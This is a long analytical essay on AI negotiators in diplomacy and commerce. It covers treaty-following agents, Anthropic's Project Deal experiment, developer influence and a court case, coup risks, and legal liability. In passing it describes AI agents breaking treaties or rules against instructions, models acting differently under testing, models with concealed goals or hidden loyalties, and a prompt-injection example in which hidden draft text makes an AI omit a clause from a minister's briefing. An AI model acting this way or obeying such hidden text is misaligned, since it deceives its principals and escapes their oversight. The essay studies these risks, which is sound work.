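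None of this requires AI, and the Americans used the Senate as their fixed limit in the Panama Canal talks. But software could make such commitments easy enough for everyone to use, and a breakdown in talks could do far more harm in a military crisis than in a sale. A principal could keep the power to change the mandate in an emergency, but if the other side knows this, it will hold out until the principal uses that power.

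### AI agents that obey a treaty

Fixed instructions can also make a promise more believable. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes that a state's AI agents should obey its orders except where doing so would break a named treaty. For example, if states A and B agreed not to use AI agents to disrupt each other's power grids, A's agent would go through several steps before acting on an order.

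1. It looks for anything in the order, or in its own plan, that might break the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant clause and considers what the clause could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it may consult other international law or the rulings of a body that the treaty has named.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with the level of legal risk that the states have agreed to accept.
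5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and can suggest another way to do the job.

Doing this before every action would take a lot of work, so the agent might research only the doubtful cases and reuse the reasoning of other agents that had faced similar cases.

The proposal is partly meant to address a problem that AI agents could create. Maas and Olasunkanmi use the term "henchmen" for agents loyal only to their government. Such an agent might break a treaty without being ordered to, because it expects the government to benefit. Other states could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. Human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, but Maas and Olasunkanmi cite research in which AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

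Treaty-following agents might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which have undermined some arms control agreements. The treaties could be much more detailed, with separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables. Governments would still have to agree on all those rules, and a longer text may contain more contradictions.

No state is known to have adopted the idea. Maas and Olasunkanmi wrote in 2025 that AI agents at the time were probably too brittle and unreliable for it. There is some evidence that AI can handle the legal work. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading contest in international law, and judges gave them average to superior scores. The judges found the arguments well organised but weaker in legal analysis.

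### Can the other side check?

B has to know that A's agents follow the treaty. A can publish their instructions, but B cannot easily tell whether the agents on A's military networks received those instructions or still have them a month later. The two states could test each other's agents before the treaty takes effect, but some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The agents' written reasoning is not a reliable guide either. Deeks and Hollis found that the chatbots they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but had not used it themselves.

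A trusted execution environment could prove which code a particular machine is running, but not that country A has no other machines. Country A could use AI agents that follow the treaty in its foreign ministry and give the forbidden work to an intelligence agency, a contractor or a human hacker. A treaty that covered all of these would again need inspectors or spies to check compliance.

A could also replace its agents. In the example of the growing army, A could sign the treaty this year and install different software next year, when it no longer fears B. B can therefore rely on the commitment only to the extent that something makes this replacement slow or visible. Even a delay could help, because B would have less reason to attack now if it could count on six months' warning.

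### Loopholes

Suppose state A orders its AI agent to find weak passwords at state B's power stations. The treaty bans disrupting the grid, and A's agent might conclude that the search disrupts nothing. B would call it preparation for an attack. Language models tend to give answers that their users will like, so each state's agents may come to favour the reading that suits their own government. The two states' agents might also settle on a shared reading that neither government wants. As the agents get better at legal argument, people will find it harder to spot a bad argument for a convenient conclusion. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that states could write answers to foreseeable tricks into the treaty and name an independent body to interpret it.

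The agreed level of legal risk could become a loophole too. Suppose an agent may take any action that has up to a 5 percent chance of breaching the treaty. If it takes 100 separate actions close to that limit, the chance of at least one breach is over 99 percent. Whether A would be legally responsible is unsettled. An agent that takes thousands of actions a day would need a much stricter limit, which would make it refuse a lot of lawful work.

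## Who gains and who loses power when bargaining is delegated to AI?

Both sides can benefit from a deal even if one benefits far more. In December 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment with its employees' own belongings, called Project Deal, to test whether a better AI agent gets people better deals.

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered to have AI agents buy and sell for them, and each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without checking with anyone, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

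Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody knew about this comparison until afterwards. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

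| What Anthropic measured | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Probably more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Yes |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 7 percentage points higher | Unclear |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | No |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is even-handed | 4.05 instead of 4.06 | No |

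The price differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A Haiku agent sold a broken bicycle for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Opus agents may get some of their advantage from finding keener buyers rather than from haggling better.

People represented by the weaker model, Haiku, don't seem to have noticed their disadvantage. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance. But a survey this small could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction, so the evidence that Haiku users didn't notice is weaker than the evidence that they got worse prices.

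Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Instructions mattered a great deal in the MIT competition, but the two results don't conflict, because every agent there ran on the same model and the instructions covered much more than tone.

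The volunteers worked for the company that made the agents and were trading with colleagues. Some asked their agents to be nice. Companies negotiating with strangers might see a larger gap between strong and weak models, or a smaller one if people checked the deals first.

If everyone had used Opus, they would have had equal access to AI, but not necessarily equal outcomes. In the machine example, two equally good delegates would still settle on 85 instead of 80 if the seller had another offer of 70. So bargaining may not become more equal even if everyone can afford AI.

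### Small states and small firms

A small delegation can't attend every meeting, but AI could help it keep up with the ones it misses. For *Diplomacy in the AI Era*, a master's dissertation at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Foloppe (2025) interviewed three experts and six diplomats from small UN missions in Geneva (Andorra, Malta, Latvia, Barbados, the Central African Republic and Nauru). The diplomats described covering several subjects each, choosing between meetings that clash, and hearing from large delegations mainly when those delegations needed support. Barbados has the added problem that its officials at home are asleep during Geneva's morning negotiations.

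The diplomats use AI, or would like to use it, to summarise meetings, draft speeches and find likely allies. Nauru's diplomat found it fairly accurate at identifying supporters and ended up co-signing a resolution. All nine interviewees thought AI could help small delegations get better results. But seven of them, including all three experts, said it would not reduce the imbalance of power, because large delegations can use it too and have more money and staff. Only the diplomats from Barbados and Nauru disagreed.

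Foloppe concludes that AI will at best leave the imbalance as it is. His conclusion rests on the opinions of nine people, none from a large delegation. Only about a fifth of the missions he approached agreed to take part.

A good reason to be more hopeful is that a delegation that can already read nearly everything gains little from reading faster. Suppose a climate conference has 120 agenda items, of which a small delegation can follow 10 and a large one 110. If the same AI system lets the small delegation follow 60 and the large one all 120, the small one gains 50 items and the large one only 10. A UN climate official presumably meant this when she said, according to the World Economic Forum, that AI could "level the playing field".

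A small delegation that can follow an agenda item may still be unable to influence it. AI can only summarise what somebody has written down or recorded, and states often settle the difficult points in private meetings that small delegations are not invited to. A large state can also offer aid or threaten to stay out of the treaty.

Small firms are in a similar position. In the earlier example of early payment, the retailer and the supplier agreed on a $1,200 discount, which left the supplier $444 better off. A supplier with a good AI delegate might get the discount down to $900 and gain $744. But if the retailer is its only big customer, it still can't walk away. AI also makes mass comment campaigns cheaper for small pressure groups, but it does the same for their opponents.

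Researchers could test whether AI is giving small delegations more power by tracking how much of the wording these delegations propose ends up in the adopted texts. If the delegations speak on three times as many items but no more of their wording is adopted than before, AI has increased their participation but not their influence on the outcome.

### Paying for a better agent

Better models usually cost more, so the gap in Project Deal suggests that money could buy better terms. Suppose Opus costs 50 cents more per negotiation than Haiku. A seller who upgrades gets $2.68 more for an item and comes out $2.18 ahead. The buyer then has a reason to upgrade too. If both use Opus, Anthropic's estimates put the price only 23 cents higher than if both use Haiku. After paying for Opus, the seller is 27 cents worse off than if both had stayed with Haiku and the buyer is 73 cents worse off, but either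 would lose more by going back to Haiku alone.

Upgrading could still benefit everyone if better agents found more good trades, but there was no clear sign of that in Project Deal. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals. The other three markets averaged about 199, though one of them also used only Opus. Opus users' extra deals in the mixed markets may have come partly at the expense of people with Haiku.

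Companies bargaining over a million-dollar contract would hardly notice the cost of the best model. People who are making small purchases, or who don't know that a better agent would help, are the most likely to have a weaker one. If they can't see that they are getting worse terms, they have no reason to switch.

The most capable model does not always win either, as Qwen3-Max's weak results as a seller showed. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiments, the outcome depended less on the choice of model than on which side delay hurt more. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 71 percent of the gains if delay hurt the seller much more, and 40 percent if it hurt the buyer much more.

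The outcomes were unequal even though both sides had the same AI. In practice, the side that can wait is often the richer one, like a retailer with cash in the bank dealing with a supplier that has wages to pay on Friday. Giving the supplier the retailer's model would not remove that advantage, but it might reduce it. Perfectly rational bargaining would have given the patient buyers 91 percent of the gains and the impatient ones 13 percent, and the models divided the gains more evenly than that. A real supplier could also hide how badly it needs the money, which the agents in the experiment could not do.

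Extra computing power lets an agent try out more plans before it makes an offer, but the benefit of each additional plan shrinks quickly. Suppose each plan's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the agent can identify and use the best plan it finds. The quality of that plan averages 50 if the agent tries one plan, 90 if it tries 9, and 99 if it tries 99, so the last 90 plans add only 9 points. A trade treaty with dozens of parties and hundreds of clauses offers far more plans to search than a sale where only the price is negotiated, so a rich state could gain more from extra computing power in the treaty talks.

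A second Project Deal could separate the effect of income from the effect of model quality. The organisers would recruit people with very different incomes, give everyone the same agent in one market, and let people pay for better agents in another. If poorer people fell just as far behind richer people in the first market as in the second, cheaper access to good models would do little to help them.

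### The company behind the model

The company that makes a model can affect a negotiation without taking part in it. How the company trains the model influences how hard it bargains, and the company's terms limit what customers may use it for. Depending on the arrangement, the company may also be able to read what customers type. If the buyer and seller of the machine both used the same company's chatbot, its servers could hold both limits, 60 and 100.

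A small bias in a widely used model could move a lot of money. Suppose one company's model handles a million deals, each with a gain of $100 to divide. If the model shifted one percentage point of that gain from sellers to buyers, sellers would lose $1 million in total but only $1 per deal. If the buyer's share normally varies by about 20 points from deal to deal, an auditor who knew what the average should be would need around 3,100 deals to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift, so a supplier with a dozen contracts would be very unlikely to detect it.

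Such a bias can be unintentional. When Liang and Xu had two companies' models swap the roles of buyer and seller, the buyer's share changed by 7 to 18 percentage points. A company could also create one deliberately. The research organisation Forethought, which studies advanced AI, warns in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the leaders of AI companies could build systems with hidden loyalties. The report notes that researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

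Competition should provide some protection if customers can detect bias, since an AI company caught favouring buyers would lose the sellers who use its models. Customers could check by running the same negotiation with several companies' models, swapping the sides, and repeating the test after every update.

The US government has gone further and argued in court that a developer's influence over its own model can threaten national security. The case, which involves Anthropic and the Pentagon, is about military use rather than negotiation, but any ministry that relies on an outside company's model has reason to follow it.

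The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. The Department of War's terms for using Claude ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and the company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting in February 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He threatened either to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth applied the label, which shuts a supplier out of defence work.

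Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. It accepted that the government makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also could not see how the department was using Claude or enforce the restrictions through software, so they existed only in the contract.

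Two courts, applying different laws, reached opposite conclusions. In August 2026 the California court ruled mostly for Anthropic. By then the government had backed away from its claim that the company had a back door into Claude, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it.

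A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In April the court had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them, or through updates. The majority accepted that a developer's influence over its model is a security concern, and held that the department "had ample support" for considering Claude a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in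 *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

If Claude is no riskier than other models, the appeals court's concern applies to every developer, because all of them shape a model before delivering it and no customer can fully inspect the result. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, supports the government, arguing that a military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology, even if the supplier means no harm.

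The case also shows how much a powerful customer can demand. The Pentagon had its own version of Claude, with a monitoring system that could not block requests and whose results Anthropic could not see. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, by contrast, was using the ordinary commercial version in 2025, and Claude refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

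Small states have much less leverage. Most of the diplomats Foloppe interviewed use commercial chatbots from American companies and say they have no control over what happens to their data. One diplomat sometimes enters sensitive information to save time. These diplomats may have access to models about as good as the Pentagon's, but they can't ask for a special version. Few of their governments have rules on how to use the ordinary version.

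### Leaders who need fewer people

Leaders rarely negotiate alone. Lawyers draft the text, officials supply the facts and diplomats do most of the talking, and any of them can object, stall or call a journalist. Suppose a president wants a secret deal that would be a scandal at home. Preparing it takes ten people, each with a 5 percent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 40 percent. If AI does the work of eight of them, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

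Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a much broader version of this argument in Forethought's report. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who might refuse to cooperate. AI systems loyal to one person could replace these people. In one scenario, a popular president installs AI throughout the government and has it put presidential orders first, with minimal legal checks. Some officials resign in protest, but the president goes ahead, and AI takes over the work of the rest.

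Davidson and his co-authors say that this would require AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025, when they published their report. Their scenarios are forecasts of what leaders might do, not evidence that any leader has done it. They expect developers to face pressure to make government systems obey the law, but they worry that a determined leader could overcome that pressure, especially in a crisis.

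A leader who uses AI to bypass officials while negotiating a deal may still need them to carry it out. Customs officers have to apply a new tariff, and trade unions can refuse to cooperate, as in Putnam's austerity example. AI would have to replace these people too, which is much harder than replacing a drafting team. A legislature may also have to approve the deal. But if no official has seen the text before the leader signs it, legislators may have little time to review it and nobody to warn them about a bad clause.

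Relying on AI could also be dangerous for the leader. A comment under *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, argues that someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because few people would be left to control it. The leader might then lose power to the AI, a risk that should make a cautious leader hesitate.

A company that supplies AI to a government could take over part of the role that officials now play. Forethought recommends that developers' contracts with governments forbid helping with a coup, and it prefers limits enforced by software because a leader can't remove them alone. Anthropic's two restrictions were much narrower, and they were written terms that software did not enforce. When the company refused to drop them, the government excluded it and could turn to other suppliers.

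This makes it hard to reduce both kinds of dependence at once. A supplier that can refuse a president's orders is a check on the president, but it is also a private company with a say in what an elected government does. Hegseth objected to that private influence when he complained about a veto. Buying from several suppliers, as the Forethought report suggests for military AI, would weaken each company's hold over the state. But it would restrain a leader only if the suppliers had similar limits. Otherwise, the leader could choose the most obedient one.

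Giving legislators and civil servants the same AI as the president would help them understand a draft treaty quickly, but it would not give them the power to block the treaty. They can do that only if the law requires their agreement and they see the text while they can still object. If a president once needed the cooperation of 40 people to make a treaty and now needs only five, the president has gained power, even if the other 35 have the same AI.

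## Who is legally answerable for what an AI negotiator does?

No major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so the state, company or individual that uses an AI negotiator is generally answerable for the AI's actions. Treaties and contracts have different rules on whether an agreement made by the AI binds its principal. Lobbying law relies mostly on disclosure, and the use of AI may reduce what has to be disclosed.

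### A clause the minister never wanted

Suppose states A and B are negotiating a fisheries treaty. A's minister tells its AI delegate to keep foreign inspectors out of A's naval ports, but the delegate accepts a clause that lets them in. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for whether A is bound by the clause. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

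Under Article 7, a person can represent a state by producing "full powers", a document in which the state authorises someone to act for it in concluding a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need the document, and other negotiators can do without it if the states involved evidently intended that. The convention defines full powers as designating "a person or persons", which on an ordinary reading rules out an AI system. Under Article 8, an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state confirms it afterwards. Article 8 also refers only to persons, so it does not expressly cover software, but it would be strange if software could commit a state when an unauthorised diplomat could not.

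The delegate's acceptance therefore does not bind A by itself, but A could still commit itself in other ways. The minister might sign the final text without noticing the clause. If the two states have agreed that a signature is enough, that binds A. If the treaty also needs ratification, A can still decline, but until it makes clear that it won't join, it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The ministry might instead let the delegate send A's formal acceptance from an official account, and B would argue that the minister had acted through a machine, as ministers once did through telegraph clerks. Article 11 also lets states consent by any means they agree on, so A and B could decide beforehand that their delegates' acceptance will bind them.

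If the minister's signature was enough to bind A, A can escape the treaty only on grounds that the convention recognises, and the relevant ones are narrow.

| Ground | What A would have to show | Would it help A? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of A's own law on making treaties (Article 46) | An obvious breach of a fundamentally important rule | Only if, say, A's constitution plainly required a vote in parliament |
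| Exceeded authority (Article 47) | A told B about the limit before its representative agreed | Not if the limit was only in the mandate |
| Error (Article 48) | A was wrong about a fact essential to its consent, and its own conduct did not contribute | Probably not, because A could have read the text |
| Fraud (Article 49) | B's fraudulent conduct led A to agree | Possibly, if B manipulated the AI |
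| Corruption (Article 50) | B corrupted A's representative | Probably not, because software cannot take a bribe |

Under the rule on exceeded authority, a limit in the delegate's mandate protects A only if B knows about it, but a delegate that reveals its limit gives away its bargaining position. A could avoid this problem by disclosing who has authority but not which terms A would accept. For example, it could tell B in writing that only the minister can agree to a clause on ports.

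The International Court of Justice rejected a similar plea of error from Thailand in 1962, in a dispute with Cambodia over the temple of Preah Vihear. French officers had drawn a map that put the temple in Cambodia, and Thailand argued that it had accepted the map by mistake. But Thai officials had received the map in 1908, asked for more copies and not objected for decades. A plea based on a mistake about the outside world would be stronger. If A and B had set their catches using a respected international database that overstated the fish stock tenfold, neither would have caused the error.

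Under Article 45, a state also loses the right to rely on any of the grounds in the table if it goes along with the treaty after learning the facts. If A finds the clause in March and lets inspectors into its ports all summer, it can't rely on those grounds in the autumn.

### Is tricking the other side's AI fraud?

Suppose B's negotiators put text in their draft, hidden from human readers, that instructed A's system to leave the port clause out of its summary for the minister. The minister read the summary and signed.

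The convention does not define fraud. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted it, thought the term covered false statements, misrepresentations and other deceitful conduct that makes a state agree to something it otherwise wouldn't. Hidden text that falsifies a minister's briefing fits that description well. B could reply that the minister should have read the treaty. Carelessness defeats a plea of error under Article 48, but Article 49 has no such exception for fraud.

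A's case is weaker if the hidden text only made the delegate concede the clause during the talks, and the minister then read and understood the clause before signing. B misled the minister about what A could have got, but not about what the treaty contained. Every successful bluff about a reservation point does the same, and few treaties would be safe if bluffing counted as fraud. Prompt injection still seems worse than a bluff, because B is secretly giving orders to A's delegate, which is closer to tampering with A's papers. Opening with extreme demands because A's model is known to give way to them would just be hard bargaining. There is very little precedent for cancelling a treaty because of fraud, so a court would have to work out most of this for itself.

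If A proves fraud, it can cancel the whole treaty, or only the port clause if the rest can stand without it. It must first notify B and, except in urgent cases, wait at least three months for objections. If B objects, the two states have to look for a peaceful settlement, and after a further year either can start a conciliation procedure, but B already knows what the inspectors saw.

### When a state's AI breaks the rules

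Suppose that B's delegate, against its instructions, breaks into the electronic files of A's embassy to read A's negotiating brief. International law protects embassy files. To hold B responsible, A must rely on attribution, the legal rule that treats someone's conduct as the conduct of a state.

The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Lawyers generally consider most of the articles customary law, though they are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. It is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and of others who exercise governmental authority, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions (Article 7).

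This is almost the reverse of the rule on concluding treaties. An AI delegate that ignores its mandate may fail to bind B to a treaty but still make B responsible for a break-in. The difference makes sense because A can ask to see full powers before relying on a signature, but it cannot protect itself from a break-in by checking the burglar's instructions.

B might argue that the articles cover people and institutions, and that no official ordered or knew about the break-in. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that states should close this gap by reading the existing articles in light of new technology, so that an AI agent's acts count as those of the state that deployed it. They think their proposal for agents that refuse to break treaties could work even if attribution stayed unclear, but would work better if states settled who is responsible, either generally or in individual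 treaties.

Maas and Olasunkanmi reject the more ambitious idea of giving the agents legal personality, which they consider unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. Legal personality could let B blame an agent that has no money to pay compensation and nothing to lose from sanctions. They set aside AI systems that negotiate treaties and those that private actors deploy, but their reasoning on attribution seems to apply to a ministry's own negotiator with little change. Attribution is harder for a private company's system, because a state does not normally answer for a company's conduct unless it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct.

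### Contracts that software agrees to

Companies are less able to disown a deal. Suppose a retailer authorises its AI delegate to buy up to 1,000 shopping carts, and the delegate orders 3,000. The supplier doesn't know about the limit and makes all 3,000.

If a human purchasing manager had done this, the retailer would probably have to pay. The manager had no actual authority to order 3,000 carts, but may have had apparent authority, which arises when a company's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that someone can act for it. The retailer created that belief by giving the manager the job and telling suppliers to deal with the manager, so it can't rely on a limit it didn't disclose. But a supplier that knew about the limit could not hold the retailer to the order.

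In American law an agent has to be a person, so an AI delegate isn't strictly an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The result is usually the same as it would be with a human agent. If the retailer told its suppliers that the chatbot could close deals, it should expect to honour those deals, just as A can't rely on a restriction that it never mentioned to B.

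Legislation removes most remaining doubt about whether a contract exists. Every US state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Under the act, two companies' electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed the terms. Its drafters thought of these programs as tools, but they foresaw that AI might one day let them act autonomously and expected courts to adapt.

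Courts have held companies to their computers' actions since at least 1972, when a US appeals court in *State Farm v. Bockhorst* made an insurer honour a lapsed policy that its computer had reinstated. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The tribunal based its decision on careless misinformation rather than on a contract the chatbot had made, and its rulings do not bind other courts.

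A company may escape a deal if the other side knew the offer was a mistake. In December 2023 a visitor to a California car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. No court ruled on the deal, but the visitor could hardly have believed the offer was genuine.

This defence becomes difficult when both sides use software, because it depends on what a person knew. The leading case is *Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's highest court decided in 2020. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's trading software sold ether, a digital currency, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer had known and intended, because the software only did what he had programmed it to do. He had set the extreme price as a fallback in case market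 data ran out, not to exploit a mistake he knew about, so B2C2 won, though one of the five judges disagreed.

Nobody programs a language model's offers in this way. The developer has never heard of the supplier, and the manager who wrote the mandate may not have imagined the deal. If a court looks only for a person who knew about the other side's mistake, it may find nobody, and the company would keep a windfall that an honest salesperson would have had to give up. Companies would then have a reason not to read their AI delegates' transcripts. A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 offers an optional alternative, which countries would still have to enact themselves. It would prevent the other party from relying on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

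### Directors who rely on AI

The retailer's directors can't pass their duties to an AI system either. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must be natural persons, so a voting board member like Kazakhstan's SKAI would be unlawful there. Directors may rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, but an AI system is not one of these people. But if the finance director presents an AI system's analysis, the other directors can probably rely on the finance director, unless they have reason to think he or she passed the analysis on without checking it.

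Two cases suggest how courts might treat a board that read only a summary. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the agreement. In the Australian case *ASIC v. Healey* (2011), directors had approved accounts that misclassified about A$2 billion of short-term debt. They pointed to the huge volume of board papers, and the judge answered that a board can control how much information it receives. Neither case involved AI, but directors who approved a merger based on an AI summary would be making a similar argument.

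Directors who are legally at fault often pay no damages. After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware let companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many have done so. A shareholder seeking damages from directors therefore usually has to prove disloyalty or bad faith. Bad faith would be hard to prove against a director who sincerely trusted a bad summary.

### Lobbying without a lobbyist

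The main US disclosure law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, defines a lobbyist as an individual whom a client pays for work that includes more than one lobbying contact with senior officials or Congress. People who spend less than 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months don't count. Companies and lobbying firms that have a lobbyist must register if their lobbying spending or income passes a threshold, and must report the issues, the amounts and the lobbyists' names every quarter.

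AI can take an employee below the 20 percent line without reducing her company's lobbying. Suppose she works 500 hours a quarter and spends 120 of them on lobbying, including research and drafting. That is 24 percent, so she counts as a lobbyist. If AI does 60 hours of the drafting and she fills the time with other work, she drops to 12 percent. She might contact twice as many congressional offices as before, but if she was the company's only lobbyist, the company no longer has to report.

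It is also unclear who makes the contact when an AI agent emails a congressional office on its own. The sensible answer is the person who set it up, since the agent is a tool, but the act's definitions don't address this. The act also has gaps that have nothing to do with AI. It excludes comments filed in public proceedings and doesn't require reports on campaigns that urge the public to write in, so a company could run a federal version of the South Coast email campaign without reporting it. Congress could close the gap created by counting hours if it counted contacts or spending instead, though this might also cover small charities whose volunteers use chatbots.

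### California's SB 1159

California has started by regulating public comments rather than lobbyists' reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. The law requires comments at local government meetings to come from real people, not AI bots, according to the Governor of California's official announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 38 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 0, and that the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37 to 0. The law should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year.

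The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), changes seven laws on matters such as public records, open meetings, state rulemaking and environmental review. It excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in these laws. People can still use AI for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A separate section forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency, but sets no penalty.

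*SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that no agency was treating AI systems as people, so the bill's effect was not entirely clear. It also reports objections from two civil liberties groups. Oakland Privacy argued that officials would have to judge which comments came from humans without clear criteria, and could do so accurately only by invading people's privacy. Californians can comment at local meetings under an alias, and a genuine campaign can send thousands of similar emails. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and ignore their request for records. Both groups said agencies could already deal with burdensome records requests.

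The protection for people who use AI themselves and the ban on faking a person's participation were amendments proposed in that analysis. They answer part of the objection, because a disabled resident can clearly use a chatbot to write a comment. But somebody still has to decide whether a comment came from that resident or from a bot, and the law gives agencies little help. It lets them use detection tools of the kind that another California law requires large AI developers to provide. As passed in 2024, that other law required tools only for audio, images and video, so unless it has since been amended to cover text, the tools will be of no use on an email.

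SB 1159 might not stop a repeat of the South Coast campaign, the case that its supporters cited most, because it is unclear whether AI wrote the emails. If a firm used residents' names without permission but wrote the letters without AI, the new ban on faking participation would not apply, though other laws on impersonation might. Letters that AI helped residents write would probably be legal if the residents agreed to send them.

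SB 1159 also does not change what lobbyists must report. An early version covered the Political Reform Act, California's main lobbying law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), but the final text does not. Covering the Act would not have made companies report AI lobbying, because it would only have established that an AI system is not a person. The Act already forbids lobbyists to fake public support or to write to state officials in someone's name without consent. AB 1736, a law on "fictitious appearances" by companies that employ lobbyists, is listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation 7.13.2026* (2026). These rules concern lobbying the state government, so they probably would not cover lobbying a regional air board.

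### Is ratification enough?

Legal responsibility determines who pays for a bad deal, but voters also need to judge whether the people in charge did their job. When a human ambassador gives up a quota, a parliamentary committee can summon the ambassador and ask what the country got in return. If an AI delegate gave it up, the minister may not know what the country got. The delegate can produce an explanation, but as Deeks and Hollis noted, it may not be the real reason for the decision.

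Unlike an ambassador, an AI delegate can be made to repeat a negotiation. A committee could have officials run the same delegate a hundred times with different instructions and see how often it gave up the quota. The officials would have to simulate the other state's delegate, which would not be available, so the results would be approximate. The results could still show whether the concession followed from the minister's mandate or was a fluke. If it followed from the mandate, legislators can hold the minister responsible as usual. The committee would need to see the mandate and the full transcript, probably in private, since publishing them would help the country's next negotiating partner.

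Ratification gives a state the chance to reject a clause that nobody wanted, provided that somebody notices it. In a treaty with many parties, the state may not have to reject the whole treaty to avoid the clause. Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention, it can often ratify with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes a clause's effect for that state, unless the treaty forbids the reservation or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. In a treaty between two states, a reservation is in effect a new offer.

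Ratification is much worse at catching a missed opportunity, because legislators compare the treaty with no treaty. In the earlier faulty-mandate example, even a parliament that knew A had won the wrong concession would have reason to ratify, since the quota is better than nothing. To tell whether A could have won a better treaty, parliament would have to know what else B might have accepted.

Many agreements also get little scrutiny at home. The United States makes most of its international agreements without sending them to the Senate for approval as treaties. In Britain, the government normally has to put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but Parliament does not have to debate or vote on it. If AI makes agreements cheaper to negotiate, there will be more of them to read. If the number of treaties rose from 20 a year to 200, a committee with 200 hours a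 year would have one hour for each instead of ten.

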